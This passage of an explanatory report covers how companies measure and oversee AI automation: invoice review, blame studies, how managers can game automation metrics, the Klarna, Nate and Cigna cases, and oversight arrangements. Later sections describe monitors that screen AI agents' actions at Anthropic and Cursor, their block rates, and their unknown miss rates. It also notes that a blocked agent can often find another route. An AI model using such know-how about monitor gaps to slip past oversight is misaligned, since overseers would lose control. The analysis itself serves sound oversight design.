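The scoring should also distinguish between different kinds of wrong answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment on trainee doctors, counted automation bias only when the trainee's answer matched the AI's deliberately wrong suggestion. A clerk reviewing invoices might accept the AI's error, correct it, or notice that something is wrong but replace it with a different mistake. Only a correction counts as a catch, but a different mistake suggests that the clerk was paying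 attention and needs better information.

Planting errors also affects the behavior the company is trying to measure, because it makes errors more common. Adding 96 errors to a month of 1,500 proposals matters little if 300 are already wrong. If only 15 are wrong, it raises the share of errors from 1% to 7%, and clerks who keep finding mistakes will probably look harder than usual. Planting eight a month for a year would raise the share only to about 1.5%, but the company would wait longer for an answer.

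The result is valid only for the kinds of error that the company plants. Old errors from its own files are realistic, but somebody noticed them, so they may be easier to catch than average. The company should also plant some difficult errors and report the catch rate for each main type separately, since a clerk may catch nearly every wrong total but almost no duplicates.

Rechecking a random sample of reviewed invoices relies on real errors instead of planted ones. If 20% of proposals are wrong, the company would have to recheck about 480 invoices to find 96 wrong proposals, which takes 48 hours at 6 minutes each. If 2% are wrong, it would have to recheck 4,800 invoices, which takes 480 hours. The second checker may also miss the same errors as the first if both use the same screen. Planting errors is therefore most useful when real errors are rare or hard to see, and rechecking is a good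 way to find out what kinds of error to plant.

### Who gets the blame

A measured catch rate is also relevant after a failure, because it indicates what the company could reasonably have expected of the reviewer. If clerks catch only 5% of planted duplicates, it is hard to argue that a clerk who approved a double payment was unusually careless, though people may still blame the clerk.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about an employee who processed bank loans in a team of two, with either an AI system or a colleague. An internal audit then found the team responsible for a failure, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than clients could repay. The story did not indicate which member was at fault.

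Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that all of it belonged to the employee. In some versions they imagined being that employee, and in others they judged someone else.

| Study | Participants | Person judged | Paired with AI | Paired with a colleague | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in all | Other | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
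| 2, minor harm | | Other | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 in all | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | | Other | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

Like Hedges' g, d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores. In every comparison, participants rated the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other team member was an AI system. The severity of the harm made no significant difference.

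In the first study, participants paired with an AI system blamed themselves more than they did when paired with a colleague, but they still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the system.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI system as less free to choose its actions, so they look to the human for an explanation. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI raised the employee's share. But the experiment measured perceived autonomy rather than changing it, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the researchers are right, people might blame employees less as agents become more independent.

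The four studies produced consistent results, which is encouraging, but none was preregistered, and all four used imagined failures at a bank. The scale also offered only two parties to blame. In a real case, people could blame the manager who set the approval rules, the company that sold the software or the bank itself. Participants might be considerably less willing to blame an employee if they had those options.

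In a "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash to protect the passengers. The result fits this idea but doesn't establish that it happened, because participants in the loan experiments didn't know how much control the employee had. They may or may not have blamed the employee for more than the employee could control. A better test would keep the failure the same, vary what the employee could see and do, and check whether participants blamed the employee less when the employee had less control.

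Nyilasy and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from earlier research, in which people readily blamed AI systems, and sometimes blamed them more than people for the same error. They think the results differ because earlier studies treated the AI as separate from the person, while theirs presented the two as a team. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because none of their four studies included an AI system working alone. How responsible reviewers feel may also differ from how much others blame them. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, people's ratings of their own contribution depended mostly on how good they thought the system was.

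Blame could help if it made reviewers more careful. In an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. This can only work when reviewers have the means to find the error. The clerk in the double payment case could not see any trace of the first invoice on the screen, so more pressure would probably have slowed approvals or led to more refusals of good invoices, without catching the duplicate. Recording what the screen displayed at the moment of approval would let a company distinguish a careless reviewer from one who had no way to find the error.

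## What happens when the automation share becomes a target

Managers can also put pressure on a workflow by setting a target for it. The automation share, α, is an obvious candidate because the software already counts it. Suppose the invoice company offers its accounts manager a bonus for every percentage point α rises. She can earn the bonus by improving the agent so that fewer invoices need review, which may take months, or by lowering the agent's confidence cut-off, which she can do the same day.

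### Why paying for one task affects the others

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee whose job has several tasks. The employee chooses how much attention to give each task, but the employer sees only imperfect measures of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measure. In the main version of the model, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another, so raising the pay for one task draws attention away from the rest. For example, factory workers on piece rates may produce more but let quality fall, and teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative thinking.

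Suppose the accounts manager has 40 hours a month to divide between moving invoices to the agent and tracing errors. Each hour she spends moving invoices raises α by a tenth of a point, which earns her $30 at the bonus rate of $300 a point. Tracing errors earns her nothing, however much it saves the company. If she cares only about money, she will spend all 40 hours moving invoices. Without the bonus, she has no financial reason to prefer either task and can follow her own judgment about what the company needs.

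That is roughly why Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract, even when output can be measured well and employees respond strongly to pay. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity is weaker when the other activities competing for an employee's attention are harder to measure.

The company could reward accuracy too, but its measure of accuracy would be noisy, so the manager's pay would depend partly on luck. In the model, a risk-averse employee values uncertain pay at its average minus ½ × r × its variance, where r is the employee's aversion to risk. The employer has to make up that difference, so tying pay to a noisy measure is expensive.

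Errors also take longer to detect than α takes to measure. The company knows June's α on the first of July, but it may not discover a double payment made in June until the supplier reconciles its accounts. By then the manager has received her bonus and may have changed jobs. The model doesn't include this delay, because the employee acts only once, but a delay would make it even harder to account for errors in anyone's pay.

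### Raising the share without improving decisions

The manager has several ways to reach her target without making the agent any better at its job:

| What the manager does | α | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 320 errors remain each month |
| Lowers the cut-off so that 1,000 more invoices skip review | 95% | 420 errors remain, if those invoices keep their 20% error rate |
| Has the suppliers behind 1,500 simple monthly invoices bill weekly | 90% | The agent makes the same kinds of mistake in smaller amounts |
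| Returns 500 doubtful invoices to suppliers and leaves them out of the count | 89% | Suppliers wait longer and send the invoices again |
| Pays all doubtful invoices at once and has clerks review them the next morning | 100% | Clerks find the same 150 errors but have to recover the money |

Weekly billing is the hardest of these to detect. It turns 1,500 easy invoices into 6,000, so the agent decides 13,000 of 14,500 invoices. If the agent still gets 2% of its automated decisions wrong, the overall error rate falls from 3.2% to 2.8%, and the manager can report progress on both automation and accuracy even though the share of money that the agent pays alone stays at 40%.

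Some of these changes could be sensible. Paying a trusted supplier first and checking later may save time at little risk, and an illegible invoice probably should go back to its sender. A rise in α therefore doesn't prove that anyone has manipulated it, but α also rises when the change is unwise.

### Containment and resolution in customer service

In customer service, the automation share can also rise when customers give up before reaching a person. A chatbot's containment rate is the share of conversations that end without passing to a person, and its resolution rate is the share in which it solves the customer's problem. Software can measure containment exactly, but it usually has to estimate resolution from what the customer does next.

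Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 conversations a month and passes 300 to staff, so containment is 70%. Of the other 700 customers, 450 get what they needed, 150 give up, and 100 phone the following week. The chatbot's true resolution rate is 45%, but software that counts everyone who stops replying as satisfied will report 70%.

Now suppose the company hides the button for speaking to a person, and 100 of the customers who would have used it give up instead. Containment and reported resolution both rise to 80%, although the chatbot solves no more problems than before. Repeat attempts can inflate the figures further, because a customer who tries three times before giving up adds three contained conversations.

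The definition matters even more when a company pays its AI vendor for each case the AI resolves. This has an advantage over a flat fee, because the vendor earns nothing when its product visibly fails. But the vendor also earns nothing when the AI hands a difficult case to a person.

Suppose a contract pays a vendor $1 for each case its AI resolves. In a difficult case, there is a 30% chance that the AI solves the problem, a 40% chance that the customer gives up, and a 30% chance that the customer insists on a person. If the contract counts silence as resolution, the vendor expects 70 cents from letting the AI try. If it excludes customers who give up, the vendor expects 30 cents, which is still a reason to let the AI try. Handing the case to a person would be better for the vendor only if it had to pay more than 75 cents for each customer who gave up.

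Klarna, a Swedish payments company, partly reversed its push to automate customer service. In early 2024 it launched a chatbot that it claimed could do the work of over 700 full-time agents, as Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* recounts. That figure measures the volume of work but not its quality. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the result had been low quality, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report. He blamed the company's emphasis on cost and said customers should always be able to reach a person.

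The correction was small at first, with two people in Klarna's pilot of remote, on-demand human agents. The company did not give up on automation. According to Entrepreneur's 2026 article, Klarna's headcount had fallen from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000, and Siemiatkowski expected it to drop below 2,000 by 2030, mainly because Klarna doesn't replace people who leave. Neither account gives figures for repeat contacts or wrong answers, so it is hard to tell how much service had deteriorated or whether the human agents improved it.

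### What a doubling target did at one software company

More detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company that set a target for output rather than for α. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

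The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and because other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

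He and colleagues also checked whether developers had merely manipulated the count. Pull requests should have shrunk if developers had started splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so developers weren't padding the count with routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output across the company rose only about 10% after the announcement, whereas pressure should have raised everyone's output quickly.

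These checks make crude splitting unlikely. The growth in size is the weakest check, because AI can produce extra lines with almost no effort. None of the checks measures how much the added code accomplishes, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

| | Baseline | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
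| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The study does not show that quality fell. The merge rate was essentially flat, according to He and colleagues, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, these measures miss service failures, code that is hard to maintain and defects that nobody has found yet. The average developer's reversals also rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, and their share declined because total output rose faster.

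The clearest change was in review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers don't seem to have neglected their work to chase the target, since they did the same amount of careful review as before. The result still looks like Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction, because the measured output doubled while each pull request got less careful review on average.

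The same thing might have happened without a target, wherever AI let people write code faster. The study has no comparison company that adopted the same tools without a target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations and found that people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI than of other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

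### Why some output measures are easier to inflate

A target for pull requests is better than one for lines of code, because a pull request is closer to something a customer might use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much this choice matters, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

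| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company that set its target in lines of code could announce a seventeenfold gain while releasing only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck in the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, so more output from one stage is a poor substitute for human effort in the next.

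To see what 0.25 implies, suppose a release needs code, X, and human effort, H, with equal weights, and both start at 1. The standard formula for output is then

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Multiplying the code by 2.8 and leaving human effort unchanged raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the 26% ceiling explains why a large gain early in the process can have a modest effect at the end.

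More software releases may not lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but use of new apps during their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study doesn't directly measure software quality or cover software that companies build for internal use, where the results could differ.

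Companies such as Google and Anthropic publicise the share of their code that AI writes. This share measures authorship and is a poor measure of who makes decisions. An engineer can decide what a program should do, have an agent write every line, and reject the result twice before accepting it, and the code would still be 100% AI-written. In He and colleagues' study of one company, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written by the end, yet people still reviewed 68% of all pull requests. At least 58% must therefore have been both written by AI and reviewed by a person.

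The share of code written by AI also depends on how verbose its code is. If AI does half of a team's tasks but uses three times as many lines as a person would, it writes 75% of the code. Managers could raise this share by accepting longer code, which may be harder to maintain.

### When a company overstates its automation

A high automation share can also help a company attract investors, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the figure. In April 2025, US federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud for allegedly doing this. Their allegations appear in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

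Nate promised to complete purchases on any shopping site with a single tap. According to prosecutors, Saniger told investors that AI did this without human help except in "edge cases", when the true automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre allegedly made the purchases by hand. Prosecutors say these claims helped him raise more than $40 million. In its parallel civil case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission puts the sum at over $42 million (SEC, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025).

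MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported Saniger's plea in December. This is the latest reported step in the criminal case, and the charges remain allegations.

If the allegations are true, Nate had an "automation rate dashboard", but Saniger restricted access to it and told employees that the data were a trade secret. A better formula would not have helped investors who couldn't see the records. They could have asked for a random sample of transactions, with logs of who or what completed each one.

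The case also shows why a published share needs a definition. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites a 2022 press investigation, which found that Nate handled between 60% and 100% of transactions manually during 2021. Up to 40% were therefore automated at times, whereas prosecutors put the share at effectively zero. Part of the difference may come from simpler software "bots", which prosecutors say Nate's engineers built in late 2021 to complete some purchases. These purchases would count towards α, because no person acted first, but they wouldn't support a claim about advanced AI.

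### A score that rises with run time

Some proposed measures could encourage wasteful use of AI even if everyone reported them honestly. Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)*, propose a score for how deeply AI has become part of an organisation's work. They calculate a raw score for each user by multiplying six factors:

raw score = T × F × R × V × C × A

T is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the AI has generated, with less weight on older work. F reflects how often the person uses AI for distinct tasks, and R lowers the score after a long period without use. V depends on seniority, C on the complexity of the tasks and A on the AI's autonomy. Another formula converts the raw score to a scale from 0 to 1,000.

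For a single task, the autonomy factor is

A = 1 + γ ln(1 + 0.18 × agent turns + 1.6 × hours of active running)

This example uses the weights and the γ value of 0.18 from Rajah and colleagues' illustrations. Suppose an agent finishes a task in 20 turns and one hour, which gives it an autonomy factor of 1.33. A worse agent keeps making mistakes and starting again, so it takes 100 turns and five hours on the same task and generates five times as many tokens. Its autonomy factor is 1.59. The single-task version of the score also multiplies by the number of tokens, so the worse agent scores about six times as high.

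None of the six factors depends on whether the work was correct, and neither does the method's estimate of hours saved. That estimate multiplies recent tokens by complexity and autonomy, so up to a cap, the agent that wasted four hours would appear to have saved its user more time than the efficient one.

Rajah and colleagues do try to prevent one kind of manipulation by giving less weight to prompts that resemble earlier ones, so a user can't raise the score much by submitting the same document repeatedly. But this would also penalise the invoice agent, which does nearly the same thing thousands of times a month. In their example values, a chief executive's use of AI counts seven times as much as the same use by a junior employee, and agentic work counts five times as much as routine work. A company that tried to maximise this score might give its executives elaborate agents and neglect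 the repetitive tasks where automation is most useful.

Rajah and colleagues present the score as a proposal, test it only on synthetic examples, and say that it doesn't replace a proper evaluation of productivity. They recommend it mainly for comparisons over time within a stable set of rules. That use may be reasonable as long as nobody's pay or budget depends on the score. If the score became a target, it could reward long, unproductive runs that a company should want to shorten.

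### Pairing the share with other measures

A company can make α harder to manipulate by reporting it with measures that get worse when someone takes a shortcut:

| Shortcut | Measure that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Lowering the confidence cut-off | The error rate in a random audit of automated cases |
| Making it hard to reach a person | Repeat contacts about the same problem, through any channel |
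| Counting customers who give up as resolved | A survey of customers who stopped replying |
| Splitting easy work into more cases | α by value, or the number of cases per supplier |
| Leaving difficult cases out of the count | A count of everything received, including what the company sent back |
| Moving review to contractors or to the next day | Total paid hours, including contractors and later corrections |

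If the accounts manager lowered the cut-off so that 1,000 more invoices skipped review, the error rate among automated invoices would rise from 2% to 3.9%. Repeat contacts would identify many of the customers the chatbot had failed, but not those who had switched to another company, so the survey is useful too.

Cost per correct outcome combines several of these concerns in one figure, but only if it includes the cost of errors, which the cost equation for α leaves out. At an α of 0.85, the invoice workflow uses 11,275 minutes a month and gets 9,680 invoices right, or 1.16 minutes per correct invoice. After the cut-off falls and α rises to 0.95, the figure drops to 0.57 minutes. But if each remaining error takes an hour to fix and that time is included, the figure rises slightly, from 3.15 minutes before the change to 3.20 after it.

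There is little direct evidence that people behave differently when a target is paired with other measures. He and colleagues recommend pairing a target with other signals, including goals for how much code people review and how thoroughly, but they didn't test this. Their study does show that a second measure can reveal what the first one misses, because the thinning of human review wasn't visible in the count of merged pull requests. Demirer and colleagues provide similar evidence by measuring several stages of the same process. Researchers assembled the extra measures afterwards in both cases, so neither study shows what would have happened if managers had watched them from the start.

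Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives some support to pairing, because in it a company can safely offer stronger rewards for one task provided it can measure the competing tasks well. But a small monthly audit might find only eight or nine errors, too few to tell a careless manager from an unlucky one. The company could still publish the audit's error rate next to α every month, but it should be wary of basing anyone's bonus on it.

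Dividing the jobs differently avoids some of this difficulty. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and offer stronger incentives only in the first. The invoice company could reward one manager for improving the agent and pay a second a fixed salary to set the cut-off and investigate errors. The first manager would then have to persuade the second that the agent was ready for more invoices.

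## How human oversight is arranged in working systems

The invoice company has to decide which invoices a clerk sees, when the clerk acts, how long each case gets and what happens when the clerk refuses one. Most working systems use one of five arrangements, or a mixture of them.

### Five arrangements and their costs

The table shows the staff time each arrangement would take if the company used only that arrangement for all 10,000 monthly invoices. A review takes 6 minutes and an audit 3, as before. The other assumptions are that a screening tool passes 5% of invoices to a clerk, and that one clerk watches live payments for 150 hours a month.

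| Arrangement | What people do | Staff hours a month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Agree to each payment before it goes out | 1,000 | People tire of approving and stop checking |
| Approval of listed actions | Agree to the 1,500 larger or more doubtful payments | 150 | The list may leave out a harmful action |
| Automated screening with escalation | Decide the 500 payments that a second AI system flags | 50 | Nobody sees what the screening misses |
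| Monitoring with power to stop | Watch payments and halt suspicious ones | 150 | The clerk has 54 seconds per invoice |
| Checks afterwards | Audit 500 payments drawn at random | 25 | The money has already gone |

Approving everything would take nearly seven full-time clerks, so the agent would save the company little. Approving everything may not be the safest choice either. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article about the coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak argue that people stop reading requests carefully once they have seen enough of them.

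TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that Cognizant, an IT services company, requires a person to sign off any transaction by its internal agents that meets a set list of criteria, such as a need for legal review. Cognizant is moving towards monitoring as its trust in the agents grows. It also has agents that check other agents' work and call in a person for particular transactions. Its chief AI officer gives no error rates, so it's hard to tell whether that trust is justified.

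Automated screening still needs people to deal with what it flags. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi reports that Anthropic sells a monitoring service that looks for signs of misuse across many requests. The customer's own security team has to read the flagged transcripts, so a company that buys the service also needs staff to do this.

Checking a random sample of decisions afterwards is the cheapest arrangement in the table. Because the sample is random, it is also the only arrangement that gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, so it is worth adding to any of the others.

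### Choosing by harm and ease of reversal

In an opinion article for the Financial Express, Arun, the chief technology officer of the IT company Wipro, proposes that companies choose between arrangements by asking how serious an error would be and how easily they could undo it. She wants them to ask both questions about each action, because one workflow can contain actions with very different risks. The invoice examples here are invented, but the controls follow her scheme.

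| | Hard to reverse | Easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm** | Paying $200,000 into a bank account the supplier has just changed. A person must authorise it. | Scheduling a $200,000 payment to a regular supplier for Friday. The agent may do it within a spending limit, if someone would notice a mistake and could cancel in time. |
| **Minor harm** | Emailing a supplier to ask about a missing order number. The agent may write only to addresses on file, and software checks the message first. | Assigning an invoice to a spending category. The agent does it alone, and people audit a sample. |

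An action can move from one cell to another as time passes. The company can easily cancel the scheduled payment on Thursday, but by the following Monday the money may be gone. An action therefore counts as easy to reverse only if someone checks it before the deadline. Arun also points out that reversing an action doesn't necessarily repair the harm. If the agent wrongly refuses a small supplier's invoice, the company can pay it a month later, but the supplier may have missed its payroll by then.

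Minor errors can also add up. One invoice in the wrong spending category hardly matters, but if the agent misfiles the same kind of invoice for a year, the company may plan next year's budget on inaccurate figures. An audit sample is a good way to find such repeated errors.

The grid is a sensible starting point, but Arun gives no evidence that companies using it do better. It also leaves out how likely the agent is to be wrong about a particular invoice, which the rules for choosing individual cases include.

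### How much staff time review needs

The 1,500 reviews in the invoice workflow take 150 hours a month at 6 minutes each, or about one full-time job. If the volume doubles to 3,000 and the company hires nobody, reviewers have only 3 minutes per case.

The clerk could insist on spending 6 minutes on each invoice, but then the queue would grow by 1,500 invoices every month. After two months, a new invoice would wait two months for a decision. The manager could clear the queue by sending fewer invoices to review, but the agent would then decide more cases alone for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

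According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If people read all of it without spending more total time on review, they would have an eighth as much time for each line.

Even at the original volume, 150 hours of staff time isn't quite enough for 150 hours of work, because invoices arrive unevenly. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary a good deal,

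average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average review time

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. If reviews take up 80% of the clerk's time, an invoice waits 24 minutes on average. At 95% it waits 114 minutes, and as ρ approaches 100% the wait grows without limit. To keep ρ at 80%, the company would have to pay for about 188 hours a month.

The clerk is there to deal with suspicious invoices. The other 38 hours, which a manager may regard as waste, allow the clerk to spend half an hour on one of these invoices without causing a backlog.

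### Automated screening at Anthropic and Cursor

People can't review every action when AI agents work at very high volumes. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (Reuters) that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic says it screens every action before the agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month.

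That comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions. Spending 5 seconds on each of a billion decisions would have taken people 1.4 million hours, the work of more than 9,000 full-time staff. Spending 6 minutes on each blocked action would take about 14 full-time staff.

Cursor's Auto-review tool works on a smaller scale and serves outside customers. Many actions by Cursor's coding agents never reach it, because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. For the rest, a small AI model judges whether the action fits the user's request and how much harm a mistake could cause. The model can open files before deciding, since a program's name may not show what it does. If it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without asking the user.

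Gomes and McPeak, who work on the tool, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. By contrast, they say, some business customers previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked.

The 7% and 40% figures aren't directly comparable, because 7% is a share of chats and 40% is a share of actions. These shares can differ widely even for the same tool. If each checked action had an independent 4% chance of being blocked, a chat with 10 of them would have a 34% chance of at least one block. The 4% figure is more comparable to the 40%, but it leaves out all the actions that the tool never checks, and the 40% comes from selected customers. Auto-review seems to interrupt people less than some earlier arrangements did, but the size of the difference is unclear from these figures.

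They also don't show how many harmful actions got through, and neither does Anthropic's rate of one in 47,000. Like a clerk's override rate, a block rate depends on both the number of bad actions and the monitor's ability to spot them. Suppose all 21,000 of Anthropic's blocks were justified. The published rate would be the same whether the monitor caught 90% of harmful actions and missed about 2,300, or caught half and missed 21,000.

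Gomes and McPeak tested their tool on cases with known answers. They took about 12 hours of sessions by Cursor's own developers, removed repeated actions and labelled the remaining 6,122. They added artificial cases of dangerous behaviour because real ones were too rare. When the tool gave different answers to the same case, they usually found its instructions were unclear. This is a good method, but they don't publish the share of dangerous cases the tool missed.

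Anthropic does publish a catch rate for another of its monitors, which has Claude assess a conversation for misuse just after responding to the user. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives the results for one model, Claude Fable 5. The check identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures cover users' requests rather than what agents do on their own. They also leave out any harmful conversations that both systems missed, because the check was measured against the classifier.

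When harm is rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more alarms than people can read. If 1,000 conversations in a million were harmful, the check would flag 780 of them and almost 10,000 harmless ones. A company would then need a second, more careful screening before it passed anything to staff, and each added stage can miss more of the harmful conversations.

### Claim denials at Cigna

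A company can have a person approve every decision without anyone reviewing the cases. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna handled some claims. Insurance rules in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process compared each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepted it. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patients' records, and one said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials.

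Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 6 minutes a claim, the work would have taken 30,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for 100 doctors. The automation share for these denials was still 0, because a doctor acted before each one took effect.

Costs help explain the design. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that it would refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Properly reviewing each claim could easily have cost more than that.

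Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so successful appeals would have been a very poor measure of how often its denials were wrong. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer found the test justified, seven months after the patient had taken it.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the process was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In court it called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Matching claims against a list doesn't require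 modern AI, but a doctor who signs 50 denials at once would be no better a safeguard if a language model had proposed them.

The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in 2023 and is still undecided. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of it proceed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the software. The judge held that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide, even if "a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling only on whether the plaintiffs' claim was plausible.

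One plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12, leaving two named plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the two sides were still questioning witnesses. Both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026 to request class-action status. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

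Plaintiffs who challenge algorithmic denials by health insurers often struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claim at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. Judge Drozd dismissed three plaintiffs because Cigna said its PxDx algorithm had not processed their claims. A company that logs what its software proposed, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took could quickly show whether an algorithm handled a claim, though the logs might also count against the company.

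### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, time, competence, and the authority to refuse without penalty. The clerk in the double-payment case had the authority to refuse, but the screen showed no trace of the first invoice. Cigna's doctors could presumably have refused to sign a denial, but at 1.2 seconds a claim they had no time to look for a reason to refuse.

Competence can fade while the other conditions stay the same. Fern Halper, an industry analyst whom TechTarget interviewed, gives the example of call centres in which AI agents take the routine calls and people get the exceptions. Junior staff used to learn the process from the routine calls, and if they no longer take any, they may not know enough to handle the exceptions. A company could keep some routine cases for trainees, which would take staff time but give it capable reviewers later.

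A person needs more than a "refuse" button to have authority over a decision. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser, told TechTarget that a company should name the person responsible for a decision and let that person stop the process without penalty, because otherwise nobody will stop it.

A company can penalize careful reviewers without meaning to. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Suppose the invoice company expects 10 reviews an hour. A clerk who spends 30 minutes telephoning a supplier about a changed bank account falls five reviews behind, even if the call prevents a fraud. The company could exclude investigation time from the target or, better, not set individual speed targets for reviewers.

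### What EU law requires

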